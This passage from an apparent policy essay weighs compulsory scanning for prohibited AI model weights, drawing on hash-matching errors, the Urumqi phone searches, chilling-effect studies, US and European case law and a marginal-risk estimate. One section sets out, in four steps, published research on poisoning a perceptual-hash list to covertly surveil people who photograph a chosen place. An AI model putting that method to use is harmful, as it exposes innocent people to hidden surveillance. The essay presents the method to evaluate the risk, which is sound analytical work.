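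Some of those people could appeal. Kamara and colleagues call appeals essential because even very accurate moderation makes thousands or millions of mistakes at this scale. They cite figures from Facebook, which removed 4.8 billion items in the second and third quarters of 2019. Users appealed fewer than 1% of the removals, and Facebook restored 10.1 million items, so more than a fifth of the appeals must have succeeded. The figures do not show how many others had good grounds to appeal but did not.

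Reviewers can also agree with the software when it is wrong. In August 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* on two fathers, in San Francisco and Houston, who had photographed their young sons' genitals so that a doctor could see a medical problem. Google's software for detecting new abuse images flagged the photos. Google's process includes human review, but the company closed both accounts and reported the men. Police investigated and cleared them, but Google refused to restore the accounts. The San Francisco father lost his phone number and more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs.

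Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, given that Google made more than 600,000 such reports in 2021. Matching files against a hash list of known images would not have caused these mistakes, because the photos were new. A search for exact copies of listed models would avoid similar mistakes for the same reason. But a government that wanted to find unlisted models, such as an adapter trained at home, would need software and reviewers to judge what each model was for. They could easily misjudge a model that a hospital had trained on medical photographs, or one that a charity had trained to recognise abuse.

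Review also exposes innocent people to the intrusion that automatic scanning is supposed to avoid. San Francisco police obtained warrants for the father's searches, location history, messages and stored files before deciding no crime had occurred. Donata Vogtschmidt, a Left Party member of the German parliament, told Meister that mistaken reports intrude on the intimate privacy of minors in particular. Strangers at a company, a clearing house and a police force can end up seeing young people's own pictures even when nobody has broken the law.

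A flagged model can reveal personal information, because people fine-tune models on their own diaries, emails and clients' letters. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got the language model GPT-2 to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data. A reviewer who ran a privately trained model to check whether it was prohibited could see passages from someone's letters. Calculating a similarity score against a reference copy would avoid this, because the reviewer would not need to run the model. An unlisted model has no reference copy, so the reviewer would have to run it.

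## How scanning spreads to other files and changes behaviour

Even a scanner that never flagged a lawful model could harm people who hold nothing prohibited. A government could use it to search for other files, and people who knew about it might give up lawful models to avoid trouble.

### Why a list of codes is hard to check

A SHA-256 code reveals nothing about the file behind it, so people who inspect a list can recognise only the files they already have. With a public list of published models, they could at least ask about any entry that doesn't appear on Hugging Face, but they can't check the entries on a secret list.

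Apple's photo scanner would have had this problem. In *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System*, Canetti and Kaptchuk (2021) found that neither a phone nor the public could confirm that Apple's codes came from the American clearing house for abuse reports. Even the clearing house could not have checked, because Apple's design filled empty slots in the list with random-looking values that an auditor could not tell apart from the code of an extra photograph.

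Auditors can do much better if they see the files. The clearing house hired Concentrix to review the images and videos behind its list, and announced that 99.99% of them were abuse material. That is good evidence about the clearing house's list, but a company that receives the list could still add entries before passing it on to its customers' phones.

A scanner for weights could also have limits built into its software. The common file formats for models begin with a recognisable header, so the scanner could ignore any file without one, such as a leaked report or a photograph. Outsiders could check this rule if the government published the scanner's code. However, a later update could remove the rule, and owners who cannot refuse updates could not stop this.

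### The phone searches in Urumqi

Police in Urumqi, the capital of China's Xinjiang region, made residents install an app called Jingwang Weishi, which compared the MD5 hashes of files on a phone with a police list and automatically reported any matches. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) analyses the list and nine months of scan results from 2017 and 2018, both from a leaked police database.

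In March 2018 the list had about 50,000 entries for photos, recordings and videos that the police called "violent and terrorist". The app carried out nearly 11 million searches on 1.2 million phones, in a city of 3.5 million people. It found 11,000 matches on about 1,400 phones, or roughly one phone in 860. The matches involved just over 1,000 different files.

| Type of material | Share of matched files | Share of flagged phones |
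|---|---|---|
| Common religious material, such as Quran readings | 57% | 12% |
| Violent or gruesome | Nearly 9% | Nearly 42% |
| Calls for violence | 4% | 4% |
| Overtly political | Not reported | 6% |
| Unidentified | 28% | 48% |

The shares of phones add up to more than 100% because one phone can hold several types. The two columns look very different. The Quran has 114 chapters and the matches included readings of all of them, so a few people with complete sets could account for many of the religious files. More of the flagged owners had violent files, but those on the list included footage of killings by Mexican drug cartels, and owning a gruesome video does not make someone a terrorist. Human Rights Watch could not identify many of the matched files because it had only their names and the police's labels to go by.

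About 10% of the more than 2,000 detainees on a leaked list from another part of Xinjiang were detained because they or a relative had downloaded or shared such files. A former detainee said that a 60-year-old man was sentenced to six years in prison for sending his daughter a recording of a religious teaching, and that she was sentenced to three years for passing it to a friend.

Chinese law defined terrorism and extremism very broadly from the start, so Urumqi is not an example of a narrow system that gradually widened. A country with independent courts and a precise offence might use the same software differently. But the case does show that accurate matching does little to protect people if the list is bad. Exact matching probably flagged almost nobody by accident, and the harm came from what the police chose to list. The list also grew quickly. In July 2019 the *New York Times* found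 73,314 codes in another app, which police installed on travellers' phones at the border. Human Rights Watch concluded from the overlap that the police had added more than 21,000 entries in about a year.

### Openly adding new targets

Democracies have also used systems built for child abuse images for other purposes, usually openly. In 2011 the High Court in London ordered BT to use its technology for blocking child abuse images to block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share hashes of terrorist images and videos. Many people would approve of both decisions, but each was easier because the technology already existed, and nobody had asked the people who accepted it for abuse images about using it for films or terrorism.

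A scanner for model weights would probably spread in a similar way, through a court order or a new law. Nudification tools would be an obvious next target, since Britain already bans supplying them, and film studios might then ask for the scanner to detect pirated films. Abelson and colleagues expected intimate images and copyrighted works to be among the first additions to any scanner on people's devices. A list that a parliament had lawfully extended would pass every technical check. Canetti and Kaptchuk think cryptography could make Apple's design much more accountable, but they accept that it cannot prevent this kind of expansion.

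### Corrupting an honest list

A government could also add targets to the list without the knowledge of the people who maintain it. In 2020 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that the Chinese messaging service WeChat analysed files sent between accounts registered outside China and used the hashes of politically sensitive files to censor users inside the country. Kamara and colleagues cite this research as evidence that somebody can deliberately add to a hash list.

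Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022), in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, tested a subtler attack, which turns an image scanner into a hidden camera. Suppose a government wants to know who visits a particular room:

1. It collects photographs of the room and calculates a set of codes close to those that visitors' own photographs are likely to produce.
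2. It takes illegal images and alters them slightly, so that they look the same to a person but produce the chosen codes.
3. It submits these images to the organisation that maintains the list. A reviewer sees genuine illegal material and adds the codes.
4. When visitors photograph the room, their phones report a match and the company decrypts the pictures. The government obtains them through a legal order or an employee it has recruited.

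The researchers added 5,000 corrupt codes to a list of 100,000 and tried the attack on two rooms and four tourist sights, including Stonehenge. The scanner flagged more than 40% of the photographs taken at these places, compared with about 1% of ordinary pictures. The attack needed far fewer codes in the published version of the study, *Experimental Analyses of the Physical Surveillance Risks in Client-Side Content Scanning* (Hooda, Labunets and colleagues, 2024). Corrupting 0.2% of a list of 500,000 let the researchers capture an average of 36% of the photographs with one matching method and 24% with another. The rate of wrong matches elsewhere barely rose, so a company watching that figure would have little reason to suspect an attack.

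These rates come from favourable conditions. Ordinary pictures stood in for the illegal ones, and the attacker could see everything the scanner flagged. The 2022 tests of Apple's NeuralHash also accepted near matches, whereas Apple planned to require identical codes. Apple's rule that organisations in two countries must supply each entry might not stop the attack, because a government could send the altered images to both.

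The attack would not work against a list of exact hashes, because an attacker cannot predict the SHA-256 hash of a photograph that nobody has taken yet. A government could use such a list only to look for files it already had. Similarity matching for weights would be more vulnerable. If a government had a copy of a campaign group's privately trained model, it might be able to build a dangerous model that closely resembled it and get the dangerous model listed. This is an inference from the image results, and nobody appears to have tried it. The scanner would still find only models, which reveal much less about people's movements than photographs do.

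### What public verification can prove

Supporters of scanning can reply that cryptography would let the public check a list without reading it, but few designs have included this. Scheffler and Mayer's *SoK* (2023), a review of research on moderating encrypted services, identified 82 systems in which users had to trust something the server held or promised, and only four of them came with a concrete proposal for checking it.

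Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) designed three such checks for systems that compare photographs with a hidden list:

- **Outside approval.** Several child safety groups each hold part of a signing key, and a valid signature requires enough of them to take part. A phone could refuse any list without that signature, so a company could not add entries alone.
- **Proof of absence.** The company can prove that a particular lawful file is not on the list. A simple way to do this is to commit to the list in numerical order. If the entries include 42 and 88, and the company proves that they are neighbours, then 50 cannot be on the list. A hidden list needs more complicated mathematics, because the company must not reveal the neighbours.
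- **Delayed notice.** People whose lawful files matched by mistake eventually find out, so the company cannot keep its errors secret for ever.

All three would work for model weights. Universities and civil liberties groups could co-sign the list, and the government could prove that popular lawful models are not on it. This proof would also catch shared vocabulary files and text encoders that officials might carelessly include.

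But a signature proves only that the groups approved a code. Everyone else has to trust that the groups examined the right file, judged it correctly and resisted any pressure from their governments. Proof of absence works only for files that someone thinks to ask about. A journalist worried about a leaked document would have to identify it, and might not want to. Users must also trust that the software on their devices follows the published design. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot fully resolve doubts about either the list or the software.

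A design by Google researchers handles some of these problems better, partly because it uses exact hashes. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the operator combine all the list's entries into one short code, which changes if any entry does. Independent witnesses could keep copies of that code, so an operator that secretly gave one person a different list would risk discovery. If a file matches, the device checks the signatures of the organisations that listed it, and treats the file as harmless if any signature is missing. If all the signatures are present, the owner has proof of who listed the file and can take both to a newspaper or a court.

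That last protection depends on telling the owner, which their design does by blocking the file or warning the user. A scanner meant to catch people with prohibited weights would probably report them secretly, so they could not destroy the evidence. Someone with a wrongly listed file might then not find out until the police arrived.

### Whether surveillance changes what people read

People may change their behaviour even if nobody misuses the list. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear being watched or punished. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about the agency's mass surveillance. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), the best-known measurement of such an effect, examines whether people then read less about terrorism on Wikipedia.

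Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* describes how Penney chose 48 articles on subjects from a list of terrorism-related keywords compiled by the US Department of Homeland Security, and studied 32 months of traffic around the disclosures. Penney fitted one straight line to the monthly views before June 2013 and another to those afterwards. The lines would roughly meet if nothing had changed that month, but views dropped immediately by over 30%, according to The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper. Penney also analysed Wikipedia's total traffic in the same way, to check that these articles were not just following a general trend. Citizen Lab's summary, also called *Chilling Effects* (2016), notes that traffic fell further for the topics that people in a separate survey considered most sensitive.

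The study became evidence in court when the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA and submitted a later analysis by Penney. The government's statistician, Salzberg (2019), argued in *Second Salzberg Declaration* that the comparison articles were unsuitable, that the data ended in July 2014 and so could not show a lasting effect, and that nothing connected the drop to the NSA programme in the lawsuit. Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, called Salzberg's analysis flawed. The case ended in February 2023 when the Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*, so the Supreme Court never considered the statistics.

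Salzberg's last point matters less outside the lawsuit, because people can change their behaviour after hearing about surveillance in general. How long the effect lasted matters more, since a brief scare would do little harm. The decline could also have other causes. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have increased interest in terrorism shortly before the disclosures, in which case some decline was likely anyway. The Signpost notes that combined figures for mobile and desktop readers go back only to 2015, so Penney's data probably missed many people on phones. A move to phones might explain a gradual fall, but it is unlikely to explain a sudden one.

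Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that after June 2013, people also became less likely to search Google for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. This makes a real effect more plausible, but many people reach Wikipedia through Google, so the two studies may partly have measured the same thing.

### What people who run models at home might do

Neither study covers people who run AI models privately, so any conclusion about them is an inference. The effect could be weaker than on Wikipedia, because a scan for weights would not record what anyone asked a model. It could also be stronger, because a match could bring the police to someone's home. Hobbyists often keep dozens of altered models whose origins they do not know. Since they could not predict which ones a government might ban next year, the easiest precaution would be to delete them all.

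Even a small effect could involve many people. If 10 million people keep lawful models and 5% of them give them up because of scanning, 500,000 people lose something they were entitled to use. That is 50 times the 10,000 holders of prohibited weights assumed in the earlier example, and five times the 100,000 people wrongly flagged in it. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure.

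Some of those people would turn to online chatbots instead. Many users run a model at home because nobody else can see their questions about an illness, a divorce or a client's accounts, whereas most online services can read what their customers type. Scanning could therefore lead people to reveal more of their prompts, even if the scanner never read any. A public list would reduce this effect, because owners could check their own files and keep the lawful ones with some confidence.

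### What surveys show about support for scanning

In a study published in 2023, Lisa Geierhaas and colleagues asked a representative sample of Germans about scanning devices and cloud storage for evidence of five kinds of crime. Most were willing to accept scanning on their own devices to fight child abuse or terrorism. Support dropped significantly for drug trafficking, drug use and tax evasion. Even among supporters, only 20% said they had no concerns about potential abuse of the system.

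The results suggest that the public might support searches for CSA image-generators, because these are closely connected with child abuse. The results are a poor guide to opinion on searches for general-purpose models, which no published survey appears to cover. Respondents might consider a banned language model as serious as a terrorist's weapon or closer to an unpaid tax bill, depending largely on how the question described it.

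The German survey also measured attitudes, and people who approve of a scan in principle may still change what they keep on their computers once it starts. A representative sample reveals little about hobbyists, a small minority who would bear most of the burden. In a 2017 survey on a related technology, O'Neill and colleagues asked people about software that decrypts and inspects web traffic on its way to the user. More than 70% were at least somewhat concerned that hackers could use it, according to Scheffler and Mayer.

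Because fewer people support scanning for lesser crimes, a government could win approval for a scanner by promising to look only for models linked to child abuse or terrorism. It could later add targets that most people would have rejected at the start. By then the software would already be on their computers, and opponents would need to win a new political fight to have it removed.

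## Whether constitutional and human rights law permits scanning everyone

Scanning could be unlawful even if voters supported it. No court appears to have ruled on a scan for model weights, so the nearest precedents concern drugs, abuse images and phone records. Based on these cases, American and European judges would probably reject a permanent law ordering companies to search everyone's files, though they might allow a short search in an emergency.

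### Tests that reveal only contraband

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable government searches. Police usually need a warrant, which a judge may issue only if there is probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence in a particular place. These rules apply only if the government's action is a "search" in the legal sense.

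The best argument that a hash scan is not a search comes from *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called the Drug Enforcement Administration, whose agent tested a trace of it for cocaine. The Supreme Court held that the test was not a search because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing cocaine illegally. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) the Court applied the same reasoning to a drug dog that sniffed a car during a traffic stop.

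Exact hash matching is much more accurate than a drug-sniffing dog. Justice David Souter, who dissented in *Caballes*, cited tests in which dogs gave false alerts between 12.5% and 60% of the time. But for a match to reveal only contraband, practically everyone who has the file must be breaking the law. Hospitals may lawfully keep cocaine, but they are few and easy to identify.

In *People v. McKnight* (2019), Colorado's highest court held that a police dog's sniff for drugs was a search under the state's constitution because it could reveal something lawful. The state had legalised small amounts of cannabis for adults, and the dog reacted to cannabis and illegal drugs in the same way. A CSA image-generator is more like cocaine, which remained illegal, while a general-purpose model that many laboratories and companies were licensed to keep would be more like cannabis in Colorado. So would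 any model if the scanner used similarity matching that also flagged related lawful models.

Judges would probably treat installing a compulsory scanner on someone's home computer as a search, even if the scanner could find only contraband, because it looks similar to what police did in two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Court held that police conducted a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car, because they had physically intruded on his property to gather information. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), it said the same of officers who brought a drug dog onto a porch.

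### What police may open after a match

The Fourth Amendment does not restrict private companies acting for themselves. Under *Jacobsen*, police may repeat a private search without a warrant if they learn nothing significant beyond what the private party found. Federal appeals courts disagree about how this rule applies when software has matched a file but no employee has opened it.

| Case | What the company's software matched | What an official opened without a warrant | Did the official need one? |
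|---|---|---|---|
| *Ackerman* (Tenth Circuit, 2016) | One of four images attached to an email | The email and all four images | Yes |
| *Reddick* (Fifth Circuit, 2018) | Files in Microsoft cloud storage | The matching files | No |
| *Miller* (Sixth Circuit, 2020) | Two files in a Gmail account | The matching files | No |
| *Wilson* (Ninth Circuit, 2021) | Four images attached to an email | The matching images | Yes |
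| *Maher* (Second Circuit, 2024) | One image in a Google account | The matching image | Yes |
| *Lowers* (Fourth Circuit, 2026) | Files in Google Drive | Three files | Yes |
| *Brillhart* (Eleventh Circuit, 2026) | One file in a Gmail account | The matching file | No |
| *Johnson* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) | Videos in Google Drive, possibly altered copies | Three or four videos | Left open |

The decision in *Ackerman* depended on the three images that AOL's software had not matched. Staff at the American clearing house, which the court treated as part of the government, could have seen private material that AOL had never examined. In *Reddick* and *Miller*, the judges relied on the accuracy of hashing. They reasoned that the officer learned nothing new because someone had already looked at an identical file.

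The judges in *Wilson* disagreed because the agent saw much more than Google's report had described, and because the Google employee had looked at another person's copy. In *Maher*, the Second Circuit also rejected the argument that Google's terms of service allowed police to open the file, but it upheld the conviction because the police had acted in good faith.

The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (2026) contains the fullest defence of hash matching. Courts taking the opposite view had compared a hash to the label on a film box, which police may read even if they have no right to watch the film. Judge Kevin Newsom replied that a hash "is the content" rather than a description of it, because a computer calculates it from the file's own data.

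Three weeks later, the D.C. Circuit decided *United States v. Johnson* (2026), in which Google's software could flag a video that matched only in part or that someone had slightly modified. The judges knew of no court that had applied the private-search rule to an inexact match, and they declined to do so. They still upheld the conviction because the detective had acted in good faith after a magistrate told him no warrant was necessary. However, the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025) describes a ruling in which the good-faith argument failed.

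This dispute matters less for weights than for pictures, because an officer who opens a weights file sees only numbers. Police could confirm an exact match by hashing the file again. To check a similarity match, they might have to run the model, which could reveal private text from its training data. *Johnson* is a good reason to get a warrant first. A warrant should rarely be difficult to get, since the magistrate in *Johnson* thought the detective's application, which relied on Google's match, had shown probable cause.

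### When a company searches for the state

The companies in all these cases chose to scan, which American law does not require. Lu explains that a company searching on the government's behalf can become its agent, and that the Fourth Amendment then applies to the company's search.

Courts differ in how they decide whether a company's search counts as a government search. The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits consider whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own interests. The Sixth and Eighth also consider whether the government compelled the search. Companies that scan voluntarily can usually show easily that their searches are private. In one case, Facebook needed only to state that it had an independent business purpose. Lu doubts that cloud companies could say the same about inspecting customers' models,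 since none is publicly known to do so now.

The best reply is that cloud companies have their own reasons to scan. Their terms already prohibit illegal and seriously harmful uses, and no company wants its servers used to plan a pandemic. This is a good defence of voluntary scanning, but it is weak if a law requires the scanning. Even official encouragement can turn a private search into a government search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railways that federal rules allowed but did not require, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted the results.

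A government might argue instead that customers consent when they accept a company's terms. Lu finds the courts divided. A California court held that a OneDrive user had consented to Microsoft's scan, while the Sixth Circuit held that an email provider's right to read messages did not end its customers' privacy. According to the DLG Learning Center's *Legal Update United States v. Lowers*, the court in that case thought Google's privacy policy reduced users' expectation of privacy, but that users had agreed to let Google, not the government, analyse their files. If a law made every company demand consent to scanning, customers would have no real choice.

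### Cloud files after Chatrie

Under the third-party doctrine, people can lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in the 1970s for bank records and dialled phone numbers, and has since refused to apply it to some digital records.

The latest refusal is the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The Court held in June that obtaining this data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan compared the records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

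A model in someone's cloud account fits that description at least as well as a location record does, but the decision covers only location data. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) treats the comparison as a starting point for protecting other cloud files, not as settled law. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, would consider whether the government had searched a person's "papers or effects", which could also protect stored files.

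Opponents of scanning will probably quote another sentence from the majority opinion: "Whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds." Taken literally, it contradicts *Caballes*, where the result depended on what the dog could find. But Kagan was answering the argument that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search. The Court seldom abandons a precedent in passing, so the contraband rule probably survives, though this is the largest uncertainty in the American law. If it does survive, a government could still argue that an exact hash scan of cloud files is not a search.

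If a scan is a search, the government has to show that it is reasonable. No judge could find probable cause to search everybody. According to Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026), Chatrie's lawyers made a similar objection to the search of Google's records, comparing it to the general warrants that the Fourth Amendment was meant to prevent. The Supreme Court left that question to the lower court. A scan for weights would lack even the limits of the *Chatrie* warrant, which covered one place and a few hours.

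Courts allow some searches without suspicion, such as airport screening, if they serve a need beyond ordinary policing. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled against checkpoints where police stopped cars and led a drug dog around each one, because the checkpoints' main purpose was ordinary crime control. The Court said police could almost certainly use a suitably designed roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. A routine scan for models that generate child sexual abuse images looks like the Indianapolis checkpoints, while a brief search for a model that terrorists were about to use would be closer to the roadblock.

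### Encryption, decryption tools and usage records

Lu argues that customers who encrypt their files have a stronger claim to privacy, much as someone who locks a briefcase does. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption makes a message hard to understand, not hard to obtain, and that police may decode a message as freely as they may translate one. Other scholars reply that a key, unlike a foreign language, shuts people out. Kerr's argument could support police who want to decrypt an archive they have lawfully seized, but it does not justify taking everyone's archives. After *Chatrie*, ordinary cloud documents may be protected even without encryption.

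Lu argues against compulsory decryption tools on First Amendment grounds, because the amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. Courts have treated some encryption code as speech. Cloud companies also promise customers privacy, and a back door would make them contradict that promise. On this argument, an order affecting every customer would need a compelling purpose and a narrowly tailored method, and Lu thinks the method would be too broad. In 2016, the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the courts never settled the question because the FBI found another way in.

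Mark Bennett and Kyle Langvardt, whom Lu cites, argue that code which merely performs a function is not protected speech. This seems the stronger position. American telephone companies have had to build in wiretapping functions since the 1990s, and few people would regard those functions as expressing the companies' opinions. A cloud company forced to write a decryption tool could still criticise the law in public.

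Lu would let governments require companies to report how much computing a customer used, when, and who paid, because companies already keep these records for their own business. Requiring companies to inspect customers' data, or to judge whether a model could serve malicious purposes, would raise much more serious constitutional problems. Lu accepts that monitoring becomes less useful as regulators receive less information. Very detailed usage logs might also deserve protection similar to what *Chatrie* gave to records that were not the contents of any message.

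File hashes are hard to classify. A government could call them business records, because many providers already calculate them for their own purposes, but a hash also identifies exactly what a customer has stored. Newsom's view that a hash "is the content" helped the prosecution in *Brillhart*, but it would also help customers who challenged a compulsory scan.

### Whether a ban on possession is constitutional

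A scan for prohibited weights also depends on a valid ban. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police looking for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of obscene film in a man's desk. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment prevents states from making it a crime merely to possess obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed a ban on possessing child pornography because buyers create demand for images that abusers make by harming children. The October 2026 appeals ruling fits this distinction, since it protected keeping AI-generated abuse images at home if they show no real person.

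Neither precedent settles whether a general-purpose model can be banned. A developer can make one without harming anybody, so *Osborne* gives little support to a ban. But a footnote in *Stanley* left room for laws against possessing guns, drugs, and recorded material that could injure the United States. A government would surely cite that footnote to defend a ban on a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The Court later declined to extend *Stanley* beyond the home, so a copy in a cloud account may have less protection than one on a desktop computer.

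*Stanley* may not apply if weights are not speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for machines, whereas people use source code to express ideas to one another. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. But an article on the law and national security website Lawfare argues that language models are a form of "pure speech" because their makers build them from human expression. Another Lawfare article argues that a model's outputs are not messages from one person to another, but that the First Amendment still gives AI systems some protection.

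Courts seem most likely to adopt the middle position. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still let the government restrict its distribution because of what the program did. Judges could treat weights the same way, although *Corley* concerned publishing a program online, not keeping it at home.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. These might resemble the rules in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly if they wanted to ban a film, and prove their case there. Under similar rules for weights, officials could not keep a model on the hash list for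 long without persuading a judge. *Freedman* also allows a brief restriction while the court decides, which would address most of the concern that a dangerous model could spread in the meantime.

### Europe's two courts

The European Court of Human Rights applies a convention that binds 46 countries, including Britain. Its most relevant decision is *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). In 2017 Russia's security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the communications of six users suspected of terrorism. Telegram said it could not do this for end-to-end encrypted chats without weakening the encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, complained to the court, which ruled unanimously that a duty to help decrypt such chats was disproportionate and violated the right to private life.

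*Podchasov* is a strong precedent against making storage companies weaken end-to-end encryption to look for models. It is weaker protection for customers whose files a company can already read. Its effect on client-side scanning is uncertain, because the scanner would read files before they were encrypted and leave the encryption itself intact. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the same court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk for national security if independent bodies authorise and supervise it, though it found Britain's safeguards inadequate. A government would argue that a scanner that reported only listed files was less intrusive than bulk interception.

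If a British scanning law violated the convention, British judges could declare it incompatible but could not strike it down. Parliament would decide whether to change it.

The EU Court of Justice is stricter about "general and indiscriminate" measures, which cover people with no connection to any crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it held that a state may order companies to keep everyone's communications records only while it faces a serious national security threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. Fighting serious crime is not a sufficient reason. The order must be temporary and open to independent review. The court set similar limits on automated analysis of everyone's records and required a person to check any match before the authorities act on it.

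Those rules concern records of who communicated, when and where. In *Schrems* (2015), the court held that giving authorities general access to the content of everyone's communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, and that no public interest can justify such a violation. It has not decided whether comparing hashes counts as such access. A government could argue that the authorities see nothing unless a file matches, while opponents could reply that software must still examine every file.

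The court's rulings on filters give exact matching some support. In *SABAM v. Netlog* (2012), it refused to let a judge order a social network to screen all stored user content for copyrighted music. But in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), it allowed an order to find and remove identical copies of an unlawful post, and in 2022 it accepted copyright filters that could adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones. A search for one listed model resembles the Facebook order. Similarity matching would probably fail the 2022 test if it often flagged lawful models related to a banned one. But these cases concerned material that people shared, and judges may well protect private storage more strongly.

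The EU Court of Justice would therefore probably reject a permanent, compulsory scan for models that generate child sexual abuse images, because its purpose is to fight crime. The court might allow a scan for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, as a response to a national security threat, but only for a limited time. A person could evade a temporary scan by keeping a copy of the weights on an offline drive until the scan ended.

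An emergency scan of home computers would also work only if the scanner was already installed, so a government might order companies to install it in advance and leave it switched off. Neither the US Supreme Court nor the two European courts have decided whether such an order would be lawful when there is no emergency.

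## How much risk scanning would remove

Even if courts allowed scanning, its value would depend on how much risk it removed beyond what other measures would remove. Any estimate rests on assumptions, though evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes some of them more plausible than others.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of marginal risk to this debate. Marginal risk is the risk that open-weight models add to what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already create. A model that repeats what anyone can read on Wikipedia adds very little marginal risk.

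The framework from Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, works out how much of it exists without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, judges how easily new defences could counter it, and states the remaining uncertainties. When they checked seven studies of misuse against these steps, Kapoor and colleagues found the analysis incomplete in six.

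They also assessed two threats themselves. In early 2024 they thought open models added little risk in finding software flaws, but that assessment is now out of date. They found a considerable added risk from fake intimate images, because a fine-tuned model lets unskilled people make pictures of a particular person. They did not think anyone could stop the spread of general image generators, many of which run on a phone or laptop, but they thought a crackdown on distributing specially tuned ones was feasible and justified.

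The marginal risk reduction from scanning is the harm a country would expect with its other defences but no scanning, minus the harm it would expect with scanning added. It therefore depends on what those other defences are.

### A careless user and a determined one

A simple way to estimate the effect of a scan is to multiply four numbers:

share of risk removed = *S* × *R* × *T* × *N*

- *S* is the share of dangerous users who keep their copy in storage that the scan covers.
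- *R* is the share of those copies that the scan can recognise.
- *T* is the chance that somebody acts on a match before the user does any harm.
- *N* is the share of those users who have no adequate substitute for the model they lose.

The inputs below are guesses, chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic. A careless user downloads a prohibited model and leaves it in a folder, while a determined user expects a search and prepares for it.

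| | Careless user | Determined user |
|---|---|---|
| *S*: copy is in scanned storage | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| *R*: scan recognises the copy | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| *T*: somebody acts in time | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| *N*: user has no substitute | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Share of risk removed | about 40% | 6% |

Most of the gap comes from the scan failing to recognise copies, since an encrypted copy doesn't match any entry on a hash list. If the scan recognised 90% of determined users' copies, it would remove 18% of the risk those users pose.

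*N* matters only if the person stays free to look for another model. If the police arrested every determined user they identified in time, the scan would remove 12% of the risk instead of 6%. But where thousands of harmless people keep the same general-purpose model, the usual response to a match would probably be to delete the file and perhaps impose a fine.

An average over all users can be badly misleading. Suppose 90% of dangerous users are careless and 10% are determined. The scan would stop about 36% of them, which sounds impressive. The share of harm it prevented would depend on who was going to cause it:

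| Share of harm that determined users cause | Share of harm the scan prevents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 6% |

Fraud and abuse images probably belong near the top of this table. A pandemic belongs near the bottom, because anyone with the patience to grow a pathogen could probably also use an archive program to hide the model's files from a scan. If a government reported only how many prohibited files its scan had found, the count would mostly reflect the risks where scanning matters least.

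### Where the copies are

Open-weight models spread widely and quickly. By July 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Beyond the Binary* (2025). Five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. But download counts are a poor measure of how many people keep a copy, because one company's servers may download the same model thousands of times, and someone who downloads a model to try it may delete it the same day.

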